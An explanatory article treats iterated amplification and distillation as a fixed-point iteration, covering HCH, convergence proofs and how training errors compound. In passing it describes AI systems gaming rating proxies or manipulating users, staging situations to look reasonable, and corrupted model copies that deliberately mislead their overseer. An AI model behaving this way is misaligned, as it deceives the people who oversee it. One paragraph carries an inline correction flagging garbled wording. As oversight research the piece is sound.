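# Iterated amplification and distillation as a fixed-point iteration: whether errors shrink or grow from round to round

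## How iterated amplification and distillation works, and what a fixed point is

Iterated amplification and distillation (often called IDA or iterated amplification) is a method for training an AI system on tasks that people cannot do or check by themselves. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in blog posts starting in 2016. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers directly, and the person moves on to harder questions with copies of the new model. Because every round applies the same procedure to the result of the previous round, we can study the method as a repeated map and ask whether it settles, where it settles, and what happens to small errors along the way.

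### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge

A machine-learning system needs a training signal that measures how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But no single person can demonstrate good economic policy, or understand enough of a large computer network to judge whether an AI is defending it properly. A system could in principle learn such tasks from long-term outcomes, but this would be far too slow. In transit planning, for example, each data point would take about ten years.

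Developers usually settle for a measurable stand-in for the real aim, such as how satisfied users say they are. Under heavy optimisation, the stand-in stops being a reliable measure of that aim, and the system may learn to make its work look better than it is or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification avoids the stand-in but relies on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the network example. The first is that someone who cannot defend the whole network can still see that the job consists of considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The second is that this person can do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

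### One round, step by step

Call the person the overseer, H, and call the model after n rounds A_n. A round then goes like this:

1. H reads a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of A_n answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion, up to a limit of k calls per question.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
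4. After many such questions, developers train a new model, A_{n+1}, on the pairs of question and final answer.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification: H plus several copies of A_n form a system that is slower than A_n but more capable. Step 4 is distillation, which squeezes the slow system's behaviour into a fast model. In symbols,

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)).$$

Only the model changes from round to round, while H stays the same. The new model isn't given the subquestions, so it may reach the answer in a different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

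Descriptions of the scheme differ in the model they start with. The 2018 paper begins with a model that answers at random. H ignores its nonsense and answers whatever H can answer alone, so the early training amounts to learning from H. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a widely read summary, instead begins with an A_0 that already imitates a human assistant almost perfectly, which makes the scheme easier to picture but assumes much more.

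In practice, the process differs from the idealised version in two more ways. Training needs far more questions than H can handle, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and this second model makes its own mistakes. They also collect answers and train the main model on them at the same time, rather than in separate rounds, so the training target changes as the main model improves.

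### One question through two rounds

Suppose the question is whether table salt, table sugar or baking soda dissolves best in water. The comparison of salt with sugar comes from Christiano's post *Capability amplification*, republished on LessWrong in 2019. Baking soda is added here to make a second round necessary. Suppose also that A_0 can recite single facts but cannot compare anything, and that H may make three calls per question.

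In the first round, H takes the smaller question of whether salt or sugar is more soluble. H asks A_0 how to measure solubility, and A_0 answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and writes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Developers train A_1 on this answer and many similar comparisons, after which A_1 can compare two substances in one step. H cannot answer the full question in this round because it would take a fourth call to A_0.

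In the second round, H needs only two calls to copies of A_1 to answer the full question. The first compares salt with sugar and the second compares sugar with baking soda, and both return "sugar". H answers "sugar", and developers train A_2 on that answer, so A_2 handles three-way questions directly.

Suppose A_1 had learned the first comparison backwards. H hears that salt dissolves better than sugar, asks about salt and baking soda, hears "salt", and concludes that salt dissolves best. A_2 then learns this wrong answer. Nobody in the second round looks at the grams again unless H becomes suspicious and uses the spare call to check.

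### Distillation by imitation or by reward

Distillation can be done in more than one way. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning, in which the new model learns to predict the amplified system's answers. They suspected that many important applications would instead need reinforcement learning, in which the new model learns to give answers that the amplified system rewards more highly. In a comment on the explainer *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano said he preferred the second approach, maximising the overseer's approval.

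One reader of Cotra's summary argued for imitation with a numerical example. The first model is a rock, and H consults two copies of the latest model in every round. After one round the model imitates one person, after two rounds a group of three people, and after n rounds a group of 2^n − 1 people. The same reader thought the version that trains on reward instead was unsafe.

That worry seems right to me, because an imitator's errors tend to have little to do with the judge, while an optimiser is pushed towards whatever the judge overrates.

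[Correction: the opening of the last paragraph is garbled. It should read "That worry has some force: an imitator tends to miss its target ...".]

Cotra's remedy is to keep the reward narrow, so that the overseer rates each action by how reasonable it looks, not by its distant consequences. Another reader asked whether a system might then create situations that make its actions look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat so that he can defeat it. The reply in the thread was that this depends on the time horizon and how the reward is calculated.

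### The same loop with a scoreboard

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built the same loop for the board game Hex and called it Expert Iteration. The slow "expert" is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations before each move. The fast "apprentice" is a neural network trained to predict the search's choice without searching. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert picks moves in them, and a new apprentice trains on those moves. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next round.

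In Hex, both halves of the loop worked well. The trained apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to copy, so distillation lost almost no playing strength. With the apprentice as a guide, the search beat the plain version in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain version's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. According to Anthony and colleagues, the rate of improvement depends on how far the expert outplays the apprentice and how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. The 2020 explainer describes iterated amplification in a similar way. Each round adds some capability a and loses some capability d, so a round is worth running only if a > d.

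DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also run this loop. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero's tree search as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that turns a way of playing into a better one. Christiano argued in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that if someone found an operator that makes a system more capable and keeps it aligned, the same loop could produce systems that are both powerful and aligned.

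Iterated amplification has no external objective. The rules of Hex or Go decide who won, but in transit planning H has to decide how much extra waiting time a cheaper line is worth. That judgement appears only in the subquestions H asks and in how H weighs the answers. Christiano and colleagues call the lack of an external objective the key difference from Expert Iteration, and they hope the model will learn the goal and the skill together.

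In the discussion under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, the commenter Charlie Steiner observed that the score also keeps the learned policy in touch with reality, because somebody eventually wins a game of Go. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter objected that iterated amplification is grounded too, because at the lowest level H answers without consulting a model. Steiner granted this for the collection of training data, but pointed out that a simulated game has a real winner even when both players are bad, a signal that H and the copies don't get.

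### From blog posts to 2026

Iterated amplification grew out of the worry that human-level AI might arrive without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and that researchers would not know how to align it. Christiano made this argument in November 2016, and Morgan S (2026) reprints it in a tenth-anniversary review of *Prosaic AI alignment*. The method fits that case because it keeps ordinary machine learning and changes only the source of the training signal. Christiano was guarded about its prospects, and *Capability amplification* rates the amplification step as less tractable than his other research problems. The 2018 paper tried the whole loop on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

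As of 2026, the method matters mainly as an influence on later research. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it with debate between AI systems and recursive reward modelling as a proposed form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to extend human supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) breaks a task into a tree of small choices for the user and credits the 2018 paper as an inspiration. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

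Tests of the assumption about splitting have had mixed results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports that delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but splitting the task lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. In the introduction to an interview with Christiano, Patel (2026) reports his view that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

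### Fixed points, gain and basins

A fixed point of a procedure is an input that the procedure returns unchanged. For example, if you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles near 0.739 and stops changing. For iterated amplification, a fixed point is a model A* that another round of amplification and exact distillation would leave unchanged, so H consulting copies of A* gives the same answers as A* alone. Cotra describes the end of AlphaGo Zero's training in these terms, as the stage when the network already predicts the search's result. In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues informally that repeated amplification converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH, an idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

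Real distillation is not exact, so each round disturbs the approach to the fixed point. The simplest model of this squeezes everything into one number. Let e_n be the error of A_n, meaning how far its answers lie from those of the fixed point on some scale. One round multiplies the error already present by a gain g, and training adds a new error δ:

$$e_{n+1} = g \cdot e_n + \delta.$$

With δ = 0.01 and no error at the start, the gain decides everything:

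| Round | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0175 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.0188 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0194 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Later | settles at 0.02 | grows by 0.01 a round | roughly doubles each round |

For any gain g from 0 up to but not including 1, the error settles at δ/(1 − g). With δ = 0.01 and g = 0.5, it settles at 0.02, where each round removes 0.01 and training adds 0.01 back. The effect of the starting error fades, so a model that begins with an error of 0.2 is down to about 0.026 after five rounds. But if the gain is only just below 1, the error can still settle at a high level. With the same δ, it settles at 0.1 for g = 0.9 and at 1 for g = 0.99. If the error is measured as the probability of a bad answer, an error of 1 means that every answer is bad.

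When g is above 1, better training helps surprisingly little. If g stays at 2 and δ is cut tenfold to 0.001, the error passes 0.31 in the ninth round instead of reaching it in the fifth.

A constant gain is a simplification, since an overseer may catch mistakes while they are rare and lose track of them once they are common. Under the toy rule e_{n+1} = 5e_n², an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and then to 0.0125, while an error of 0.3 grows to 0.45 and then passes 1. An error of 0.2 stays the same. Starting errors below 0.2 all shrink toward zero and form zero's basin of attraction.

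Adding a distillation error δ to that rule shrinks the basin. With δ = 0.01, the error settles near 0.011 if it starts below about 0.189. With δ above 0.05, there is no fixed point, so the basin disappears and the error grows from any start. Christiano hopes that a broad basin of this kind exists for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help its overseer correct it.

The arithmetic is certain, but it may not describe real training well. Errors differ from question to question, which a single number can't show. A low gain also brings training close to the fixed point even if the fixed point is bad. In the kitchen example, g depends on how many of A_1's comparisons H relies on and how many wrong ones H notices, while δ depends on how often training fails to reproduce a correct answer. Whether the iteration converges depends on what g and δ correspond to when the overseer is a person and the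 model is a large neural network, and on whether either stays constant from round to round.

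## The idealized overseer that the iteration is meant to approach

The intended fixed point of iterated amplification is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In *Humans Consulting HCH* (first published in January 2016), Christiano (2018) imagines a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they could use the machine. The person can therefore consult a perfect copy of themselves, who can consult another perfect copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

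Call any rule that assigns answers to questions a policy. HCH is then a policy that amplification leaves unchanged:

$$\mathrm{HCH} = \mathrm{Amplify}(H, \mathrm{HCH}).$$

This is an equation, which may have one solution, several or none. For ordinary numbers, x = x/2 + 1 holds only for x = 2, x = x holds for every number, and x = x + 1 holds for none. All three cases also occur for HCH, depending on how H uses the machine.

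We can also build up to HCH from below. In the appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano starts with an empty policy that never answers anything. One round of amplification gives H working alone, the next gives H consulting people who work alone, and after n rounds the result is a tree of people n levels deep. His informal argument that this sequence converges depends mostly on "some simple ergodicity assumptions", which the appendix doesn't spell out. (A process is ergodic, roughly, if its long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it started.)

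### A predictor in place of perfect copies

Nobody can make perfect copies of a person. The version that developers could build has a prediction algorithm P where the copies would be. Christiano defines HCH^P as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P:

$$\mathrm{HCH}^P = P(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, \mathrm{HCH}^P)).$$

In HCH^P, the person consults P's imperfect imitations, which rely on further imperfect imitations. Christiano warns that this is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, which would be P's best guess about the ideal tree of perfect copies. HCH^P will generally predict less well, but developers can train it because they can put a real person in front of the current machine and record the answer, whereas nobody can record an answer from HCH. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, makes the same point about a variant that trains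 on reward, where nobody can supply the scores that HCH would give.

A good predictor of single answers can still go wrong on a tree of them. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives an example in which H answers either 0 to question a and 1 to question b, or the other way round, and P can't predict which. P's best prediction for each question is a fair coin flip. The two answers always add to 1, and P may even have enough information to work this out. But if P simulates the two answers separately and adds them, it gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Checking P on one question at a time won't reveal the fault, because each prediction is as good as it can be.

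That post gives up on predicting large trees of real people in this way, but says the tree of simulated people would still be useful. The simulated tree amounts to a collaboration among clones with slightly different personalities. For example, if you ask a simulated Bob for his favourite colour twice, he may give different answers.

Real training can't reach HCH. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitation leads to HCH only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH^P can't be more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would probably be less capable. We assume for now that distillation is exact, so P makes no errors and the two definitions coincide.

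### When every question splits into simpler ones

Even with perfect copies, the definition might not determine an answer. In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could ever end. If H responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of H will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that passing a question on unchanged creates an infinite chain of copies in which nobody does any work. But the recursion ends if H answers the easy questions and splits the rest into parts. Kennaway concluded that H should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than the original in some well-ordered sense.

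With that rule, we can prove convergence in a few lines from the definitions, assuming exact distillation. A question has depth 0 if H answers it without consulting the machine, and depth d if the deepest subquestion H asks has depth d − 1. We claim that A_n gives the same answer as HCH to every question of depth below n, whatever A_0 was.

A_1 copies H's unaided answers, so it agrees with HCH at depth 0. Suppose A_n agrees with HCH at every depth below n, and take a question of depth n. H's first subquestion has a depth below n, so A_n returns the same answer as HCH. H therefore asks the same second subquestion as with HCH, and so on to the last. H's final answer is then the one H would give with access to HCH, which is HCH's own answer, and A_{n+1} learns it exactly.

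The same claim shows that the fixed point is unique. If the rounds start from any fixed point, the policy never changes. But after one round it must agree with HCH at depth 0, after two rounds at depth 1, and so on, so it must have agreed with HCH at every depth from the start.

Take the job of adding up a list of numbers. If the list has one number, H reads it out. Otherwise H cuts the list in half, asks the machine for the sum of each half, and adds the two answers. A list of eight numbers has depth 3. Suppose that A_0 answers 100 to everything:

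| Model | 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A_1 | 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| A_2 | 3 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| A_3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 800 |
| A_4 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 31 |

Each round gets one more column right, and none of the 100s remain in A_4. But the error on the full list more than doubles in each of the first three rounds, from 69 in A_0 to 769 in A_3, before vanishing in the fourth. A developer who watched only the full-list column might well stop training one round early. With exact distillation, a gain above 1 on some question therefore doesn't rule out convergence. The small errors of real training are a separate question. "Right" here means only that the model agrees with HCH, so if H believed that 3 + 1 = 5, the rounds would converge just as reliably to wrong sums.

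One of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks has almost the same structure. The model sums a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern with wildcards. H replaces the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results.

Their shortest-path task breaks Kennaway's rule, because to find the first step of the route from x to y, H begins by asking the model that same question. H then gets a second candidate, half the time by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are real neighbours, H keeps the one that looks closer to y. The induction doesn't cover this case, but the model learned the task anyway, probably because H can look up real edges of the graph and keeps receiving candidates that didn't come from the model. So strictly simpler questions are enough for convergence but apparently not necessary.

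Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses the same kind of induction. H receives a snapshot of a running computer program, carries out one step by hand, and asks the model how the program ends from the new snapshot. Each call is one step closer to the end, so a model at the fixed point answers correctly for any program that halts. If the snapshots must be short enough for H to copy, this covers every problem solvable with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

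Reaching the fixed point may still take a huge number of rounds. A program that counts through every 40-digit binary number takes about a trillion steps. If H advances it by one step per question, the depth is about a trillion, and so is the number of rounds. H needs far fewer rounds if it halves the number of steps with each question, as with the list. To find the state after 2^40 steps, H asks for the state after 2^39 steps and then for the state 2^39 steps after that. The depth falls to 40, and 41 rounds are enough.

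A commenter on Hubinger's proof objected that some of these problems would probably take far too long for any physical machine to solve. If so, nobody will ever train a model all the way to the fixed point, and safety arguments about the fixed point don't establish anything about the models people do train. Another commenter replied that results about the optimum still give some reason for confidence, just as people trust a reinforcement-learning algorithm more if it provably converges given unlimited data and compute. The objection is sound as far as proof goes, because a real model could agree with HCH on every question of depth 10 and be hopeless at depth 40.

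### Repeating, reversing and going in circles

Without the rule that questions get simpler, HCH may have many solutions or none. This result and the next few cases are derivations, so they can be checked without experiments.

Suppose H handles every question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its answer. Amplification then changes nothing, so every policy is a fixed point, and an error in A_0, such as placing Paris in Spain, is still present in A_1000.

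Suppose H asks the machine a yes-or-no question and gives the opposite answer. A deterministic model then has no fixed point, because its answer flips every round. A model that answers at random does have one. If it answers yes with probability p, then H answers yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal at p = 1/2. But plain rounds reach that point only if they start there. Each round multiplies the distance from 1/2 by −1, so a model that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.1 and then back to 0.9.

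Mixing old and new models solves this. Let a share m of the training answers come from the amplified system and the rest from the current model. Then

$$p_{n+1} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2m)\,(p_n - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

and the distance shrinks for any m strictly between 0 and 1. With m = 1/4, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and on towards 1/2. (Christiano and colleagues averaged recent versions of their model for a similar reason, to keep training stable.) Mixing wouldn't help if H exaggerated the machine's leaning instead of reversing it, since a blend of the old model and a more extreme one is still more extreme than the old one. And 1/2 isn't much of a prize, because a model that reaches it has learned to toss a coin.

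The coin toss example generalizes. Suppose there are finitely many questions and possible answers, H makes at most k calls per question, and each call draws the model's answer afresh. A policy is then a finite list of probabilities. The probability that H gives a certain answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the exchanges that could lead to it, and each of these is a product of H's probabilities and the model's. The result therefore changes continuously with the policy. The possible policies form a closed, bounded, convex set, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. So some version of HCH always exists if answers may be random. But the theorem does not determine how many versions there are, and nothing ensures that the rounds come near any of them.

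If neither H nor the model answers at random, the rounds must end in a cycle. In an Alignment Forum discussion of HCH, participants pictured a policy as a lookup table from messages to messages, with each message under 10 kilobytes. A human in a box reads a message, queries the table as often as necessary and writes a reply, and all these replies together make the next table. There are finitely many tables, so the sequence must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat in a cycle, which is a fixed point if its length is one.

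One participant remarked that the rounds can take very long to reach the cycle, and that the cycle itself can be long. For example, if there are ten yes-or-no questions, one for each binary digit of a counter, and H works out the counter's next value from the current digits, the rounds pass through all 1,024 tables before returning to the start.

Developers could force questions to get simpler by attaching a budget to each. H must give every subquestion a smaller budget, and must answer alone when the budget is zero. Vaniver suggested a similar scheme, in which each question carries a record of how often people have already split it. With budgets, the uniqueness proof applies, and the rounds lead to a tree of fixed height. But the unique answer may still be meaningless. If the H who reverses everything says yes when working alone, the answer is yes for every even budget and no for every odd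 one.

### The universal answer and other attractors

In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it raised the practical worry that the process probably has many fixed points, some of which may be weird. HCH could return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into writing the same text. Or it could answer that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it asked whether an approximation would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions if the questions aren't well-founded. If one of the solutions is bad, he thought, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method to find the good one on its own.

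A strict splitting rule does a lot of that work. Suppose A_0 gives the universal answer to every question about lists, and H falls for it every time. H still reads out a single number without consulting anyone, so A_1 gets single numbers right, A_2 gets pairs right, and after four rounds the brainwashing text has gone from lists of eight. A universal answer can hold out only if H consults the machine about everything, if a copy of H would write it unprompted, or if flawed training keeps putting it back. (Arguments that persuade each reader to pass them on are a subtler form of the same danger.)

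Brainwashing texts may not be the most likely problem. The Alignment Forum discussion focused less on exact fixed points than on attractors, which are sets of answers that tend to produce more answers from the same set. For example, very sad text might lead a person to write more very sad text, and careful answers might encourage further careful answers. An attractor lasts only if, after one answer strays from the pattern, the next strays less. A sequence of flashing lights that works only when someone copies it exactly would therefore be a poor attractor. Extreme versions of ordinary human tendencies would be much more stable.

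This was speculation, with no experiment behind it. But HCH does have a weakness that a crowd of different people lacks. The same person answers at every point of the tree, so the next reader shares whatever susceptibility let the pattern in. Budgets and splitting rules don't fix this, because if H tends to answer gloomy questions gloomily, the unique HCH does too.

### Whether the limit is worth reaching

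Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has argued at length against Christiano's plan, used a Go-playing network to show how an iteration can converge on a disappointing result. The network is recurrent, feeding its internal state back into itself, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. The developer then runs the original from that state for another 200 steps and trains again, hoping that play will keep improving while the goal stays the same. If the original network stops improving at some point, however long it runs, the shortcuts lead only to that point. The process doesn't use final scores, which could reveal bad moves, so the only standard is the opinion the network converges to. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the system it starts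 from could become very smart in the limit.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected humans to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has little time.

AlphaGo Zero avoids Yudkowsky's problem because games of Go end. The value of a position depends on later positions, which are closer to the end, and the rules determine the value of the final one. Go therefore meets the splitting condition, with the rules serving the same role as H's unaided answers in HCH. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) describes how this corrects mistakes. If the network rates a bad position too highly, the search will steer towards it, but the positions that follow turn out worse than predicted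 and the rating comes down. For iterated amplification, Mennen advises accepting that distillation does some harm and making sure that the next amplification step repairs it. With H at the bottom of the tree, that works for mistakes H can recognise, but nothing in the tree corrects a mistake that H makes everywhere.

The quality of the answers also depends on how far people can split a problem. Christiano's test case in *Capability amplification* is a textbook on general relativity, written by people who have never studied calculus and work for one day each. Perhaps nobody can learn the theory in a day, in which case the tree would have to produce a correct textbook without anyone in it understanding the subject, which he said "sounds like a hard problem".

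Two years later, cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to longer material. He said that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it doubted that one day is enough to become fluent even in calculus.

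Some abilities provably can't be divided among copies of H. In another of Christiano's examples, H's brain contains a random function, and the only way to evaluate it is to give H the input at one bit per second. If each copy of H works for one day (86,400 seconds), no copy can evaluate an input of 100,000 bits. A random function has no pattern that would let several copies work out the value together, so no number of rounds will produce it, although one person could do it in two days. HCH is therefore not the same as one person thinking for a very long time. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on many short-lived people doing nearly as well as one long-lived person on the questions that matter.

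A participant in the forum discussion was optimistic for a more general reason. They argued that if human researchers can find a way to align AI, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them should find it too, and that if the imitation drifts into some strange attractor, the researchers would have done the same. A skeptic pointed out that researchers differ from one another, and that each retains far more from one day to the next than a person in HCH can put into a message. Developers could add variety by imitating a whole team instead of one person, but the messages would still limit how much people can pass on.

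Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, though he thought it could still go wrong. He doubted that developers could safely and realistically build such exact imitations, or that people who last a single day could achieve as much. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be split up. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and testing them.

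## How small errors grow with each round and with the depth of a question

With exact distillation, the model eventually agrees with HCH on every question that H can split into simpler ones. In real training, the model gets some answers wrong, and later rounds build on them. How fast the damage grows depends on the kind of error, so ordinary mistakes and corruption need separate equations. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sum, is an error in the answer to one question. Corruption affects a whole copy of the model, which then works against H whatever H asks it.

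### Ordinary mistakes

Let e(d) be the share of questions of depth d that the model answers differently from HCH. Suppose that H never slips, so the amplified system goes wrong only if at least one of its k subanswers is wrong. Each subanswer is wrong with probability at most e(d − 1), and the chance that at least one of k things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Training then adds at most δ:

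$$e(d) \le k \cdot e(d-1) + \delta, \qquad e(0) \le \delta.$$

Working up from the bottom gives

$$e(d) \le \delta\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^d).$$

The sum in brackets is the number of questions in the whole tree, including the one at the top. Each of them brings its own chance δ of a fresh error, and the bound assumes that a fresh error anywhere spoils the final answer. For k = 2 and δ = 0.001:

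| Depth | Questions in the tree | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 127 | 12.7% |
| 8 | 511 | 51.1% |
| 9 | 1,023 | no useful limit |

The bound holds at depth d after d + 1 rounds, and further rounds don't loosen it. As with exact distillation, errors from early rounds eventually stop affecting answers at a given depth. For example, no error made before A_44 can affect A_50's answers at depth 6.

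The single-number equation e_{n+1} = g·e_n + δ is misleading here. With g = 2, it predicts that the error doubles every round forever, but in the tree a mistake moves up one level per round and disappears after reaching the top. The error keeps doubling only if developers use each new round to take on questions one level deeper, which is what the method is meant to do.

The shape of the tree matters less than its size. If a job has 64 smallest pieces, H can split it two ways at a time (127 questions, for a bound of 12.7%), eight ways at a time (73 questions, 7.3%) or all at once (65 questions, 6.5%). For a job with a million pieces, split ten ways at a time, developers would need δ below about one in 11 million to keep the bound below 10%.

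The bound doesn't require mistakes to be independent. But it understates the risk of error if H makes mistakes, or if δ is larger on the subquestions H asks than on the questions developers test. It can also greatly overstate the risk, because many wrong subanswers don't make the final answer wrong. If one transit plan costs three times as much as another, a 10% error in either estimate doesn't change which is cheaper.

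Let s be the share of wrong subanswers that spoil H's answer. Then sk replaces k in the equation. With k = 2 and s = 0.5, the error at depth 6 is at most 0.7%. With s = 0.4, it stays below 0.5% at any depth. The error levels off if sk is less than 1, meaning that on average fewer than one of the k subanswers would spoil H's answer if it were wrong.

The size of s depends on H's task. When H adds up the two halves of a list, almost every wrong half gives a wrong total, so s is close to 1. In the shortest-path task of Christiano and colleagues, H can check part of the answer. To find a distance, H asks for the first step of the route and then looks up whether that step is a real neighbour of the starting point. If it isn't, H returns a question mark, so an error that would have gone undetected becomes an admitted failure. The check still misses a wrong step to a real neighbour. H was a program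 in those experiments, so they don't measure s for people.

### Corruption

Now suppose that a copy of the model is sometimes bad through and through. It tries to mislead H on easy and hard questions alike, and one such copy is enough to make the whole system bad. Let q_n be the probability that a copy of A_n is bad. The next model is good only if all k copies were good and training added no new corruption:

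$$q_{n+1} = 1 - (1-\delta)(1-q_n)^k.$$

While q_n is small, this is roughly k·q_n + δ, so the gain is k again. But here H's unaided answers don't stop the growth, because H is assumed to consult copies about everything. With k = 10, δ = 0 and a starting probability of one in a million:

| Round | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 | 99.995% |

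Starting from one in a billion only delays this by three rounds. When δ is 0, a model with no errors stays error-free, but even a tiny error rate grows. When δ is above 0, the only fixed point is certain failure (q = 1), because a fixed point with q below 1 would need (1 − δ)(1 − q)^{k−1} = 1, which is impossible unless δ and q are both zero.

This model's assumptions are pessimistic. H can answer easy questions without consulting any copies, so the copies' errors don't affect those answers. H might also ignore or outvote a bad copy. And the formula treats the ten copies as independent, although copies of one network are likely to go wrong together. In the extreme case, the copies are either all good or all bad, and q is the probability that they are all bad. Consulting ten is then no riskier than consulting one, and the failure probability rises by only about δ per round.

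Distillation may even remove rare corruption. If 10% of the training answers to a question are bad, a model that imitates the full range of answers will be bad 10% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer will drop the bad ones, provided that the good answers mostly agree. (By the same logic, it makes a bad answer permanent once most of the training data contain it.)

Much therefore depends on whether corruption is independent of the question. A copy that misbehaves only on certain inputs is closer to the first model, and the danger depends on how often H's subquestions are among those inputs.

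### Where the distillation error comes from

Both equations take δ as given, but one source of it is the new model's limited capacity. The new model has to do in one step what H and several copies of the old model did together, and after many rounds it is supposed to approximate an exponentially large team. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether a student model can represent its teacher in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They used reinforcement learning to improve small language models on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then trained the original models on the improved models' answers. These students matched their teachers, but on grade-school mathematics the student fell well short when the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right.

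Early rounds of iterated amplification may resemble the favourable case, because the amplified system is only slightly better than the model. Later rounds would be more like the unfavourable case unless developers keep enlarging the model. All the training questions also share the model's capacity, so an improvement on one family of questions can reduce accuracy on another.

The moving training target is another source of error. In the 2018 experiments, the experimenters discarded each question-and-answer pair only after the model had trained on it about ten times, so some training answers were out of date. This part of δ should shrink if developers let training settle, but it returns whenever they raise the difficulty.

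The learned stand-in for H can also add errors. Christiano and colleagues consulted the real H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task and otherwise used a model that predicts H's decisions. This predictor needs continual updating because it must predict how H will react to subanswers from a changing model, and its old training data don't fully cover the new situations. Each amplified answer takes three to ten calls to the predictor. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions, ten decisions can add 0.1 percentage points to the error, which is the entire δ of the worked example.

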